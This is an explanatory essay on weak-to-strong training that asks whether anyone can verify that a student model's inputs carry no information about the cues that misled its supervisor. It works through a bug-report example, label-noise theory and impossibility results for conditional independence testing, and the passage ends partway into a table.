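# Can anyone verify that a student model's inputs carry no information about its supervisor's misleading cues?

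## What has to be independent of what?

In supervised learning, a model learns to reproduce the labels attached to a set of examples. In weak-to-strong training, those labels come from a supervisor, either a person or a smaller model, that is less capable than the student model learning from them. Some of the labels are wrong, and the hope is that the student will learn the task without learning the mistakes. One proposal is to withhold from the student the evidence that misled the supervisor, so that the mistakes look like random noise. This proposal depends on a conditional independence claim, which is easy to misstate.

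Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI designed the usual experiment for this setting in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They fine-tuned a small language model, the supervisor, on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on correct labels. Their score is the fraction of the performance gap between the supervisor and this comparison model that the student closes. If the supervisor gets 60% right, the comparison model 80% and the student 70%, the score is one half. On language tasks, GPT-4 students with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap. On the data behind ChatGPT's reward model, which predicts which of several answers people prefer, students usually recovered about a tenth.

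It is a little odd that the students recovered anything, because, as Burns and colleagues point out, a student that simply fits the labels should become a perfect copy of its supervisor given unlimited data. Explanations of the gain therefore rely on some difference between the two models or some limit on the training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity in the student, heavier regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions) and stopping before the student has learned the errors. Withholding evidence needs neither, because if nothing in the student's input predicts the errors, even a perfect learner with unlimited data cannot reproduce them. Burns and colleagues tested the extreme case by flipping correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as a weak model's. Students trained on these labels became substantially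 more accurate than the labels themselves.

People who considered hiding information from systems much more capable than the student were skeptical of the idea. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* considers whether a model that knows little about people would answer questions honestly instead of predicting what a person would say. It is mostly pessimistic, arguing that the environment will inevitably leak something about how humans answer questions, and that safety that depends on keeping a fixed set of facts hidden from an ever more sophisticated learner is "security through obscurity". The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of contest entries on getting models to report what they know, describes proposals to compress a model's internal state until it no longer reveals what a human will believe. The Center's counterexample is that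 the most efficient compression might work by simulating the human, and so carry over the human's errors. Both objections concern leaks, so the term needs a precise definition.

### A reviewer who goes by the badge

Suppose a software project receives bug reports, and the true answer, $Y$, is whether a report describes a real bug. A reviewer has no time to read the code, so they mark a report "real" if the reporter has a reputation badge and "not real" otherwise. The badge is the supervisor's cue, $E$, and the reviewer's verdict is the supervisor's label, $L$. The student's view, $V$, consists of the code and the crash trace (the record of what the program was doing when it failed), but not the badge. Suppose also that anyone able to read the code and trace can tell whether the bug is real, and that the badge matches the truth for 80% of real reports and 80% of false ones.

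If the badge is independent of the code and trace once the truth is fixed, then for any given kind of code, 80% of real reports carry a badge and get the label "real", and 80% of false reports carry no badge and get the label "not real". At every value of $V$, 20% of the labels are therefore wrong but the majority label is right, so a student that learns the majority label makes no errors.

Suppose a fifth of the reports concern code in an older style. Newcomers, who have no badge yet, find most of the real bugs in it, while long-standing members with badges tend to misread it. The badge misleads 60% of the time for this style. It can still agree with the truth 80% of the time overall if it misleads only 10% of the time on the other reports. For 1,000 reports, the two situations compare as follows.

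| | No leak | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels on the older style (200 reports) | 40 (20%) | 120 (60%) |
| Wrong labels on all other code (800 reports) | 160 (20%) | 80 (10%) |
| Reviewer's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a student that learns the majority label | 100% | 80% |

With the leak, the student gets every report on the older style wrong, which makes it exactly as accurate as the reviewer it was supposed to surpass. The reviewer's accuracy is the same in both columns. More labels of the same kind would only make the student more confident in the wrong answer. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, report a related result for a regression model in which some examples belong to a minority group, such as cows photographed away from pasture. When the minority's share was the same in the supervisor's training data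 and in the data it labelled for the student, the student always overtook the supervisor given enough labels. When the shares differed, the student could fail to overtake the supervisor even with unlimited labels.

Independence is more than the student strictly needs. Had the badge misled 40% of the time on the older style, the majority label there would still have been right, and a student with enough data would still have found the truth. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves a general result of this sort: for errors whose rate varies with the input, a method that converges to the best classifier on the noisy labels also converges to the best one on the clean labels. But it is hard to know whether the error rate for each coding style is above or below one half. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label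 Noise*, conclude that when the error rate may depend on both the input and the true class, learning from noisy labels alone is impossible without some clean labels or strong assumptions about the data. Conditional independence is one such assumption, and it is convenient because it settles the question for all styles at once.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The formal definition comes in the form that Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, use. In the letters of the example, $V$ and $E$ are conditionally independent given $Y$, written $V \perp\!\!\!\perp E \mid Y$, if

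$$p(v, e \mid y) = p(v \mid y)\, p(e \mid y)$$

for every value $y$ that can occur. Equivalently, $p(e \mid v, y) = p(e \mid y)$: to someone who already knows whether the report is real, the code and trace say nothing further about the badge. The condition allows $V$ and $E$ to be strongly related overall, and they should be, since both track the truth. If half of all reports are real, a report picked blind has a badge with probability 50%, and one whose trace shows a genuine crash has a badge with probability 80%. That is not a leak. A leak is whatever dependence remains after fixing the conditioning variable, $Z$, which here is the true answer and in other applications may include further information that the student is allowed to have, such as the programming language.

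The claim $V \perp\!\!\!\perp E \mid Y$ is about the badge, but the student trains on the verdict instead. The verdict's errors look like noise to the student when $V \perp\!\!\!\perp L \mid Y$, which is the standard definition of well-behaved label noise. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, calls noise instance-independent when the corruption is conditionally independent of the features given the true label, so that a table of flip rates, with one row for each true class, describes it completely. When the rates also vary between inputs within a class, the noise is instance-dependent, like the reviewer's noise in the right-hand column above.

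Label noise is relatively easy to learn from when its rate depends only on the true class. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, showed why in a similar setting, where web pages are classified from two views, the words on the page and the words of the links pointing to it. If the two views are independent given the class, then for a learner that reads only the page, a rough guess from the links is a noisy label with one error rate for positives and another for negatives. They proved that any concept class learnable under ordinary random noise is also learnable under this kind, as long as the two rates add up to less than 1.

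The sum condition covers cases where the majority label is wrong. Suppose a lenient reviewer rejects 10% of real reports and accepts 60% of false ones, so that most false reports are labeled "real". The two error rates add up to 0.7, which meets the condition, and anyone who knows them can correct the majority by changing a randomly chosen third of the "real" labels to "not real". Real reports are then mislabeled 10% + 30% = 40% of the time and false reports 60% − 20% = 40% of the time, so the majority label is right for both. If the rates are unknown, Blum and Mitchell try different numbers of flips and compare the resulting classifiers on a separate test set.

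They found the assumption somewhat plausible, because whoever writes a page usually doesn't write the links to it. But their theorem implies that a weak guess plus many unlabelled pages is enough to reach arbitrarily high accuracy. They concede that the theorem can be read as showing why the assumption is "not really so plausible after all", since the conclusion it leads to is so strong.

How do the claim about the badge and the claim about the verdict relate? The second can hold where the first fails. Suppose badges come in bronze and gold, gold badges are commoner among people who write in the older style, and the reviewer only checks whether there is a badge at all. Then the code does reveal something about the badge, but nothing that affects the verdict, and the student is safe. In the other direction, write the probability of a verdict as a sum over the possible badges:

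$$p(l \mid v, y) = \sum_e p(l \mid v, y, e)\, p(e \mid v, y) = \sum_e p(l \mid y, e)\, p(e \mid y) = p(l \mid y).$$

The middle step uses the first claim to replace $p(e \mid v, y)$ with $p(e \mid y)$. It also replaces $p(l \mid v, y, e)$ with $p(l \mid y, e)$, which requires a separate condition, $V \perp\!\!\!\perp L \mid (Y, E)$, meaning that the reviewer's verdict depends on the code and trace only through the truth and the badge. *A Bunched Logic for Conditional Independence* (2020) lists the underlying rule, contraction, among the standard axioms for reasoning about conditional independence.

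The inference fails without the extra assumption. Suppose the reviewer also rejects, without reading it, any report whose crash trace is longer than 200 lines. The badge may still be independent of the code and trace given the truth, but every real bug with a long trace gets the label "not real". The student sees the trace, so it can learn that long traces mean no bug. A team that checked only the badge would correctly find no leak from it, but would miss the effect of trace length. If trace length is counted as a second cue, the first claim is false, because $V$ contains the trace length. Unless errors happen to cancel, the first claim implies the second only when the list of cues is complete.

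Ordinary weak-to-strong experiments do not satisfy the condition because the small model reads the same text as the student, so its label is a fixed function of $V$. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object to treating such labels as noisy for this reason, because no outside process corrupts them and the label for each input is either right or wrong. In the bug-report example, the randomness comes entirely from the student not seeing the badge, so it disappears if the code reveals the badge.

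The third claim is for answers that are numbers. Let $Y$ now be the severity of a bug from 0 to 10. A student that minimises squared error converges to the average label at each value of $V$, which splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[L \mid V] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid V] + \mathbb{E}[L - Y \mid V].$$

The first part is the best possible prediction of the truth, and the second is the supervisor's mean error. If the mean error does not vary with $V$, the student is off by the same constant everywhere, and subtracting that constant corrects the predictions. Suppose the reviewer scores badge-holders one point too high and everyone else one point too low. Where half the reporters hold badges, the errors average to zero. If 80% of those reporting on the older style hold badges, the mean error there is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the student will rate such bugs 0.6 points too severe.

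A constant mean error neither implies the second claim nor follows from it. Suppose the reviewer's scores are off by three points for one module and by one point elsewhere, and in both cases are too high as often as too low. The errors are not independent of the code, but they average out, so the student still converges to the truth. Now suppose the reviewer moves every score halfway towards 5, so that a 9 becomes a 7 and a 1 becomes a 3. This error depends only on the true severity, so the second claim holds, but the mean error still varies with the code and the student learns the compressed scale.

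### What a test promises

Checking the first claim on data requires a sample of reports with the badge, true answer, code and trace recorded for each. A test is a rule for deciding from such a sample whether to report a leak. A null distribution is any distribution of the data under which there is no leak. One example is a project where badges are equally common among real reports in every coding style, and likewise among false ones. There are many null distributions, because independence given the truth doesn't restrict how common each style is or how often the badge is wrong.

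The level of a test is the highest false alarm rate it is allowed across all cases with no leak. At a level of 5%, the test should raise an alarm in at most one out of twenty samples from a project with no leak. Power is the probability of an alarm when there is a leak, and it depends on the leak. If badges in other styles mislead 20% of the time, a test may almost always catch a style whose badges mislead 60% of the time but almost never catch one whose badges mislead 21% of the time.

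When nothing is held fixed, a permutation test of independence guarantees the level. It compares the data with copies in which one variable has been shuffled. It also works among reports that share the same true answer. For example, suppose five of ten real reports are in the older style, and six of the ten carry a badge, including one in the older style and all five of the others. If style and badge are unrelated among real reports, all 210 ways of placing six badges on ten reports are equally likely. Only ten of these, or 4.8%, are as lopsided as the data, counting both directions, so a test at the 5% level rejects independence. The guarantee holds for any sample size and needs no theory of how badges come about.

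This test has little power on so few reports. In the leaky project above, 40% of real reports in the older style carry a badge, compared with 90% of other real reports. With five reports of each kind, the test detects the leak in only about 22% of samples. With fifty of each, it would almost always detect it.

The shuffle needs groups of reports with the same value of $Z$. Severity on a continuous scale provides none, since no two reports have exactly the same severity, and testers then fall back on methods whose guarantees hold only as the sample grows. Here Shah and Peters separate two promises. Write $\alpha$ for the level, $n$ for the sample size and $P$ for a null distribution. A test has uniform level if

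$$\limsup_{n \to \infty}\ \sup_{P}\ \Pr\nolimits_P(\text{alarm}) \le \alpha,$$

and pointwise level if

$$\sup_{P}\ \limsup_{n \to \infty}\ \Pr\nolimits_P(\text{alarm}) \le \alpha.$$

Uniform and pointwise level differ only in the order of the two operations. With uniform level, there is a single number of reports, say 5,000, beyond which the false-alarm rate is close to 5% or below for every leak-free project. With pointwise level, each leak-free project has such a number, but the numbers may have no upper limit. One project might need 5,000 reports, and another, where the share of badge-holders rises and falls many times as severity increases, might need 5 million. Someone who has 5,000 reports and doesn't know which project they are in therefore has no guarantee about the false-alarm rate. For this reason, Shah and Peters treat uniform level as the least one should want in practice. They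 prove that if $Z$ is continuous and the null distributions are unrestricted, no test can have uniform level and also detect anything.

Detecting a leak and certifying that there is none are separate tasks. A test detects a leak when it raises an alarm that would have been unlikely without one, and the test's level, which limits its false-alarm rate, supports that conclusion. Certifying that there is no leak means asserting, with a stated error rate and stated assumptions, that the leak is absent or smaller than a stated size. The level doesn't support that assertion, because a test that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero and would still pass the project with the misleading badges every time.

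## Why can no test both avoid false alarms everywhere and detect a leak?

Let the true answer again be a bug's severity on a continuous scale from 0 to 10, and let it be the conditioning variable $Z$. A team has $n$ reports with known severities and wants a test for leaks that gives a false alarm at most 5% of the time, however severity, code and badges are related in a leak-free project. The team could meet this requirement by ignoring the reports, rolling a twenty-sided die and raising an alarm on a 1. Shah and Peters proved that no test that meets it is more likely than the die roll to detect a leak.

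### The theorem

A distribution has a density if it spreads its probability over a volume, with none of it concentrated on single points, lines or surfaces. Write $\mathcal{P}_M$ for the set of all null distributions of $(V, E, Z)$ that have a density and keep every variable strictly between $-M$ and $M$, where $M$ may be infinite. Write $\mathcal{Q}_M$ for the distributions that meet the same two conditions but have a leak. The theorem holds for every sample size $n$, every level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, every $M$ and every test, including tests that use random numbers:

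$$\text{if } \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}_M} \Pr\nolimits_P(\text{alarm}) \le \alpha, \text{ then } \Pr\nolimits_Q(\text{alarm}) \le \alpha \text{ for every } Q \in \mathcal{Q}_M.$$

This is true for every $\alpha$, including the test's own worst false-alarm rate, so a test's power against any leak is at most that rate. If a test catches some leak in 90% of samples of 5,000 reports, it also raises false alarms in 89% of samples of that size on some leak-free projects, and in 89.9% on others.

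Shah and Peters point out that bounding the data doesn't make a useful test of conditional independence possible, even though averages of bounded data behave well in large samples, uniformly over all the distributions allowed. This is a little surprising, because a bound does help with a similar result that Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 for testing whether a distribution has mean zero. In that problem, a tiny chance of an enormous value can shift the mean without showing up in the sample, and a known bound on the data rules out such values.

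They also derive a version for uniform level, the weaker promise that one sample size will do for all null distributions. For any sequence of tests,

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}_M} \limsup_{n \to \infty} \Pr\nolimits_Q(\text{alarm}) \le \limsup_{n \to \infty} \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}_M} \Pr\nolimits_P(\text{alarm}).$$

Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, notes that uniform level is barely weaker than exact level. Suppose a test's worst false-alarm rate is at most 5.5% from some sample size onwards. Cancelling one in eleven of its alarms at random lowers that limit to 5% and reduces the test's power by only one eleventh. As the sample grows, the share of alarms to cancel shrinks to zero.

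The theorem doesn't require the badge or the coding style to be continuous. Shah and Peters remark that their proof also works when $V$ and $E$ take discrete values, such as badge or no badge. Only $Z$ has to be continuous, because if $Z$ took just two values, one could test each group of reports separately.

### Writing the cue into the decimals

The proof starts with a test and a leaky project, and constructs a leak-free project in which the test raises an alarm about as often. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can happen. In it, $Z$ follows a standard normal distribution and $D$ is the digit in its thirtieth decimal place. The other two variables are $V = D + N_V$ and $E = D + N_E$, where $N_V$ and $N_E$ are independent standard normal noise.

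Anyone who knows $Z$ exactly also knows $D$, which leaves only two independent noise terms in $V$ and $E$, so there is no leak. But the correlation between $V$ and $E$ is about 0.89, and $Z$ appears unrelated to either, so a test that ignores the thirtieth decimal place of $Z$ will almost always raise a false alarm on a reasonably large sample.

Shah and Peters show how to do something similar to any leaky distribution. Suppose the cue is a reputation score between 0 and 1 instead of a badge. One report has severity 6.4213… and a reporter with score 0.8731…. The proof uses binary digits, but decimals work the same way:

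1. Cut off the digits after some point, leaving a severity of 6.42 and a score of 0.87. Round $V$ in the same way.
2. Write the digits of the score after the digits of the severity, which gives a new severity of 6.4287. It differs from the old one by less than 0.01.
3. Add a little random noise to each variable, so that the result has a density. The noise in the severity has to be less than 0.0001, so that the digits 87 remain legible.

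Write $\tilde V$, $\tilde E$ and $\tilde Z$ for the new variables and $g(\tilde Z)$ for the score that one reads off the new severity. The new score is $\tilde E = g(\tilde Z) + U$, where $U$ is the noise from the last step and is independent of everything else. Therefore

$$p(\tilde v, \tilde e \mid \tilde z) = p(\tilde v \mid \tilde z)\, p_U(\tilde e - g(\tilde z)) = p(\tilde v \mid \tilde z)\, p(\tilde e \mid \tilde z),$$

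which is the definition of conditional independence. Someone who knows the new severity already knows the score up to noise, so the code has nothing to add.

Cutting the digits off later makes the new reports closer to the old ones. Shah and Peters can keep all $n$ new reports within any distance of the old ones, however small, with probability as close to 1 as they like. If the set of samples on which the test raises an alarm is a finite collection of boxes, a tiny shift can change the test's result only for samples near the edge of a box, and these are rare. So if the test raises an alarm on the leaky project with probability above $\alpha$, it also does so on the new, leak-free project, which means it doesn't have level $\alpha$.

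A test could, however, check whether the third and fourth decimals of the severity repeat the score. Its alarms would then depend on digits so fine that the shift does matter. Any set of samples that trigger an alarm can be approximated by a finite collection of boxes, with an error of tiny volume. But the new distribution is squeezed into thin slices of space, and these might lie mostly where the approximation is wrong. Shah and Peters therefore construct many encodings of the score, one for each of the $K!$ permutations of the $K$ values the code can take, so that the resulting distributions hardly overlap. A set of tiny volume can't contain much of every one of these distributions, so at least one mostly avoids it, and they use that one as the null distribution.

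The encoding is chosen after the test is fixed. Anyone who knew the encoding could write a test that decodes it, but a different encoding would get past that test. He and colleagues call this weakness the test's "blind spot".

### Why a large distance doesn't help

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If two distributions are at distance $d$, the alarm rates of any test on $n$ reports differ by at most $nd$. If a null distribution were extremely close to a leaky one, the test couldn't reliably tell them apart. This explains the result about the mean, where every alternative has null distributions arbitrarily close to it, but it doesn't explain the result about leaks.

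Shah and Peters describe a leak that is at least 1/24 away from every bounded null distribution. In their example, $Z$ is uniform between −1 and 1 and independent of $V$ and $E$, and the pair $(V, E)$ is uniform over all pairs in the same range that share a sign. Suppose a null distribution $P$ on this range is at distance $d$ from the leaky one, and $f(Z)$ and $g(Z)$ are the means of $V$ and $E$ given $Z$ under $P$. The product $(V - f(Z))(E - g(Z))$ has mean zero under $P$ because $P$ has no leak. A short calculation shows that its mean under the leaky distribution is at least $1/2 - 4d$. The product lies between −4 and 4, so the two means can differ by at most $8d$. Therefore $1/2 - 4d \le 8d$, and $d$ is at least 1/24.

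Lauritzen proved more generally in 2024, in a result Sutherland cites, that if a sequence of null distributions converges in total variation distance, its limit is also a null distribution. Every leak is therefore a positive distance from the set of null distributions, but that doesn't make leaks detectable.

A test has to fix in advance which events raise an alarm, but the event that best distinguishes a leaky distribution from a null distribution may differ for each null distribution. In an example based on one of Sutherland's constructions, the severity scale is divided into narrow "high" and "low" strips. In high strips, 75% of reports are in the older coding style and 75% carry a badge, while in low strips both shares are 25%. Style and badge are independent within each strip, so there is no leak. In the leaky project, severity makes no difference, and the share of reports with each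 combination of style and badge is the average of its shares in the high and low strips.

| | High strips | Low strips | Leaky project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older style, badge | 56.25% | 6.25% | 31.25% |
| Older style, no badge | 18.75% | 18.75% | 18.75% |
| Other code, badge | 18.75% | 18.75% | 18.75% |
| Other code, no badge | 6.25% | 56.25% | 31.25% |

In the leaky project, 62.5% of older-style reports carry a badge, compared with 37.5% of the others. With equally many high and low strips, the distance between the two projects is 1/4, however narrow the strips are. Someone with a map of the strips could tell the projects apart with a few dozen reports, by counting older-style reports with badges in high strips and other reports without badges in low strips. These reports make up 56.25% of all reports in the project with strips and 31.25% in the leaky one.

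Without a map, the projects are nearly impossible to tell apart. Suppose there are a billion strips of equal width, severities are spread evenly over the scale, and a coin toss for each strip decides whether it is high or low. A sample of 5,000 reports contains about 12.5 million pairs, and each pair has a one-in-a-billion chance of sharing a strip, so the chance that at least one pair shares a strip is at most 1.25%. If no pair does, each report depends on a separate coin toss, and the sample has exactly the same distribution as one from the leaky project.

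Any test's alarm rate, averaged over the coin tosses, is therefore within 1.25 percentage points of its rate on the leaky project. If the test catches the leak 90% of the time, at least one arrangement of strips gives it a false-alarm rate of 88.75% or more. Making the strips narrower shrinks the 1.25-point gap toward zero. Shah and Peters state more generally that some leaks are well separated from every single null distribution, but mixtures of null distributions come arbitrarily close to every leak.

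The strips are just as bad as the leak for a student that sees only the code. Suppose the reviewer again scores badge-holders one point too high and everyone else one point too low. In both projects, the mean error is 0.625 − 0.375 = 0.25 points for the older style and −0.25 points for other code, and the student will learn both errors. An alarm about the strips would be false by definition, because there is no dependence once the exact severity is fixed, yet the student is no safer than it is with the leak. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from holding fixed a number with infinitely many digits, which can carry far more information than anybody means by "severity".

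This problem doesn't arise when testing whether $V$ and $E$ are independent without holding anything fixed, because there is no third variable whose digits could hide the relationship. A permutation test then controls the false-alarm rate exactly. But with a continuous $Z$, shuffling badges between reports of different severity would destroy the legitimate relationship between badge and severity along with any leak.

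Ordinary independence testing has limits too, since no test is good at finding every kind of dependence at a given sample size. But any fixed kind of dependence can be detected with enough data. Sutherland constructs a permutation test that keeps its level at every sample size and, with probability one, makes only finitely many mistakes as the data accumulate, whether or not the variables are independent. The test is run at level $\alpha/n^2$ when there are $n$ observations. These levels have a finite sum, so false alarms eventually stop. The threshold for an alarm still shrinks towards zero, so any real dependence eventually exceeds it.

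### A simulation with waves

He and colleagues doubt that information buried in distant digits explains why conditional independence tests so often fail on ordinary data. Shah and Peters ran a simulation with a less contrived relationship. They drew $Z$ and two noise terms $N_V$ and $N_E$ independently from a standard normal distribution and set

$$V = f_a(Z) + N_V, \qquad E = f_a(Z) + N_E, \qquad f_a(z) = \exp(-z^2/2)\,\sin(az).$$

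The function $f_a$ is a smooth wave that fades as $z$ moves away from zero, and $a$ sets how quickly it oscillates. Between $z = -2$ and $z = 2$, it completes about four cycles when $a = 6$ and more than eleven when $a = 18$. No value of $a$ creates a leak, because only the two independent noise terms vary once $Z$ is fixed.

They applied their own test, which predicts $V$ and $E$ from $Z$, subtracts the predictions from the actual values, and checks whether the residuals are correlated. They made the predictions with boosted regression trees, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees. At each sample size they tried (100, 1,000 and 10,000), they found an $a$ for which the false-alarm rate exceeded 5%.

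The false alarms come from regression error. If the trees fail to learn the wave, it stays in both residuals and makes them rise and fall together. If the trees missed a tight wave completely, the residuals would have a correlation of about 0.22, which a test with 1,000 observations would almost always detect. For any fixed $a$, the regression should learn the wave given more data, and the false alarms should fade. But a larger $a$ brings them back, so the test's level is at best pointwise, holding for each fixed wave but not uniformly over all of them.

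Shah and Peters prove that their test has uniform level when the conditional means come from a set of functions whose complexity has a known upper limit. The waves together exceed any such limit because the complexity of $f_a$ grows exponentially with $a$. Shah and Peters report that other conditional independence tests fail on the same examples for a similar reason, but those tests have no uniform guarantees, so it is usually harder to see which assumption has failed.

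### Tests that are right only eventually

Most tests in use guarantee only pointwise level, but such tests can still be useful. The ordinary t-test for a zero mean has pointwise level for all distributions with finite variance, and its power approaches 1 against every nonzero mean as the sample grows, even though Bahadur and Savage's result rules out any useful test with uniform level. A conditional independence test with the same properties would at least detect every leak given enough data.

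No such test exists, as Sutherland proved in September 2026. For any sequence of tests with pointwise level $\alpha$,

$$\inf_{Q} \limsup_{n \to \infty} \Pr\nolimits_Q(\text{alarm}) \le \alpha,$$

where $Q$ ranges over the leaky distributions with a density. In other words, for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a leak against which the test's limiting power is at most $\alpha + \varepsilon$. At a level of 5%, for example, some leak will escape the test at least 94% of the time in the limit, however many reports the team collects.

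The proof assembles a bad null distribution piece by piece. Suppose a test had limiting power of at least 30% against every leak.

1. Place a leak in one section of the severity scale and nothing suspicious elsewhere. At some sample size $n_1$, the test raises an alarm almost 30% of the time. Replace the leak with strips so narrow that the alarm rate at $n_1$ hardly changes. The project is now leak-free.
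2. Place a new leak in a second section of the scale, and make reports from that section so rare that a sample of $n_1$ almost never includes one. If $n_1$ is 5,000, one report in 500,000 is rare enough to keep the chance of including one below 1%. The project leaks again, so at some larger sample size $n_2$ the test raises an alarm almost 30% of the time. Replace this leak with strips as well.
3. Continue in the same way with a third section, a fourth, and so on.

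The finished project has no leak, but the test's false-alarm rate returns to nearly 30% at each of the infinitely many points $n_1, n_2, n_3, \ldots$. Pointwise level at 5% requires the rate to settle at 5% or below in every leak-free project, so the test doesn't have it. By the same argument, if a test's power approaches 1 against every leak, there is a leak-free project where its false-alarm rate keeps returning arbitrarily close to 100%.

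Sutherland shows that the result doesn't depend on the sharp jumps between strips. It still holds if the test only has to control false alarms for null distributions that have a continuous density and in which the relationship of $V$ and $E$ to $Z$ also varies continuously, and if all the leaks have infinitely differentiable densities. In this version, the strips become waves that get weaker from one section to the next, while their frequency can be as high as the proof requires.

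Compared with Shah and Peters's theorem, there is still some room for a useful test. Under uniform level, power is at most $\alpha$ against every leak. Under pointwise level, it only has to come close to $\alpha$ for some leaks, and Sutherland describes a test whose limiting power is above $\alpha$ for all of them. It relies on a measure of dependence, $\Delta$, which lies between 0 and 1 and equals 0 exactly when there is no leak. To compute it, take an event $A$ about the student's view, such as "the code is in the older style", and an event $B$ about the cue, such as "the reporter has a badge", and average the gap

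$$\left| \Pr(A \text{ and } B \mid Z) - \Pr(A \mid Z)\,\Pr(B \mid Z) \right|$$

over $Z$. Then $\Delta$ is a weighted average of these gaps over a long enough list of pairs of events. For the leaky project in the table, the gap for style and badge is 0.3125 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625.

To estimate $\Delta$, Sutherland splits the sample in two. One half supplies estimates of the conditional probabilities, by averaging within narrow bins of $Z$, and the other half supplies the average gap. The bins become narrower as the sample grows, but slowly enough that they fill up with data. For every distribution, with a density or without one, the estimate $\hat\Delta$ converges to $\Delta$. The tester then chooses a threshold $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the size of leak from which detection should be certain in the limit, and raises an alarm at random with probability $\alpha + (1 - \alpha)\min(1, \hat\Delta/\delta)$.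 The limiting alarm rate is therefore

$$\alpha + (1 - \alpha)\min(1, \Delta/\delta).$$

With $\alpha$ at 5% and $\delta$ at 0.1, this is 5% without a leak, 5.95% for a leak of size 0.001, 52.5% for one of size 0.05 and 100% for any leak of size 0.1 or more. With a smaller $\delta$, the test catches smaller leaks. But if $\delta$ shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, so that every leak eventually exceeds it, Sutherland's impossibility result applies and the test no longer has pointwise level.

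This result is more a proof of possibility than a practical tool for the team with the bug reports. The estimate converges for every project, but no single sample size is large enough for all of them. If one were, the test would have uniform level, which Shah and Peters's theorem rules out. With 5,000 reports, a team still can't tell whether an estimate of 0.1 comes from a leak or from a badge share that oscillates too quickly for the bins to capture.

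Sutherland's impossibility theorem also settles some older claims. In 2012, Györfi and Walk announced a test that would make only finitely many mistakes under any distribution. Their proof contained an error, and Györfi and colleagues repaired it in 2023 by assuming smoothness, which left open whether a test exists without such assumptions. The theorem implies that none does. A 2011 paper on a popular kernel test would also have implied a universal guarantee, but its proof had a gap, and the theorem rules out that guarantee too.

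Boeken and colleagues (2026) had asked a related question about finite-precision tests, which measure each variable to some finite number of digits before returning a verdict and may return none. According to Sutherland, they showed that no such test can eventually tell leaks from non-leaks for all distributions, and left open whether assuming a density would help. Sutherland answers that it wouldn't. Boeken and colleagues' topological criterion requires that the null distributions form a countable union of closed sets, meaning sets that contain the limits of all their convergent sequences, and that the leaky distributions do too. Convergence here is weaker than in Lauritzen's result, and under it the projects with ever narrower strips converge to the leaky project in the table. Sutherland builds a family of bounded densities around this example and shows that its null distributions can't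 form such a union. For any given test, null distributions that defeat it can be found within the family arbitrarily close to every member.

### Which assumptions make testing possible again

All of these results depend on how broad a set of null distributions the test must control false alarms over. Shah and Peters's theorem applies if the set includes every null distribution with a density, and Sutherland's applies if it includes every one that varies continuously with $Z$, however quickly. Sutherland cites several tests for narrower sets, including one by Boeken and colleagues, that assume a limit on how quickly the distribution of $V$ and $E$ changes as $Z$ changes. These tests control false alarms uniformly over the null distributions within that limit, in some cases at every sample size, and their power against any fixed leak within it approaches 1 as the sample grows.

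In the bug-report example, a billion strips would require the share of badge-holders to jump between 25% and 75% when severity changes by a hundred-millionth of a point. A team might reasonably assume that a one-point change in severity moves the share by at most five percentage points, which excludes the strips. The assumption needs a numerical limit, because assuming only that the share varies smoothly wouldn't exclude Sutherland's waves, which are also smooth.

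A test can also meet both goals if part of the distribution is known. One kernel test, studied by He and colleagues, compares $V$, $E$ and many functions of them with their conditional means given $Z$. If all those means are known exactly, they prove that a simple threshold keeps the false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$ at every sample size, and that with suitable kernels the power approaches 1 against every fixed leak. The test is very conservative, because its threshold shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ when $1/n$ would be about right. But it shows that the whole difficulty for tests of this kind lies in estimating the conditional means. Shah and Peters likewise note that conditional independence is testable when the distribution of one variable given $Z$ is known, as it would be if the team assigned the badges itself by a lottery with known odds for each severity.

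If the team only assumes that the badge share changes slowly, it can't confirm this from the reports. A sample from the project with a billion strips looks the same as a sample from the leaky project, where the share doesn't change at all. An alarm from a test that relies on the assumption is therefore evidence that either there is a leak or the share changes faster than the team believed. To decide between the two, the team needs to know how people get badges.

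## Does the impossibility apply when the true answer is a yes or no?

The impossibility does not apply when the true answer is a yes or no. A bug report is either real or not, so any reasonably large sample contains many reports with the same true answer. A team can therefore test for a leak without assuming anything about how people get badges. The impossibility returns when the truth is a number on a continuous scale, or when the team also wants to hold fixed something that rarely repeats. A separate problem arises when the team has only a good guess at the truth.

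### Shuffling within each answer

The team can run one permutation test on the real reports and another on the false ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) justifies this by treating the examples that share a value of $Z$ as a separate population, in which badge and code are independent if there is no leak.

Sutherland proves that this approach works for any discrete $Z$, even one with infinitely many possible values. The test numbers the groups in order of first appearance in the data, runs a permutation test in group $i$ at level $\alpha/2^i$, and raises an alarm if any of these tests rejects. Since $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$ at every sample size. If each group's level is also divided by the square of the group's size, then with probability one the test makes only finitely many mistakes as data accumulate, whether or not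 there is a leak.

Suppose half the reports in each coding style are real in the leaky project with 1,000 reports. If the first report is real, the real reports get a level of 2.5% and the false ones get 1.25%.

| | Real reports | False reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the older style | 100 of 500 | 100 of 500 |
| Badges in the whole group | 400 | 100 |
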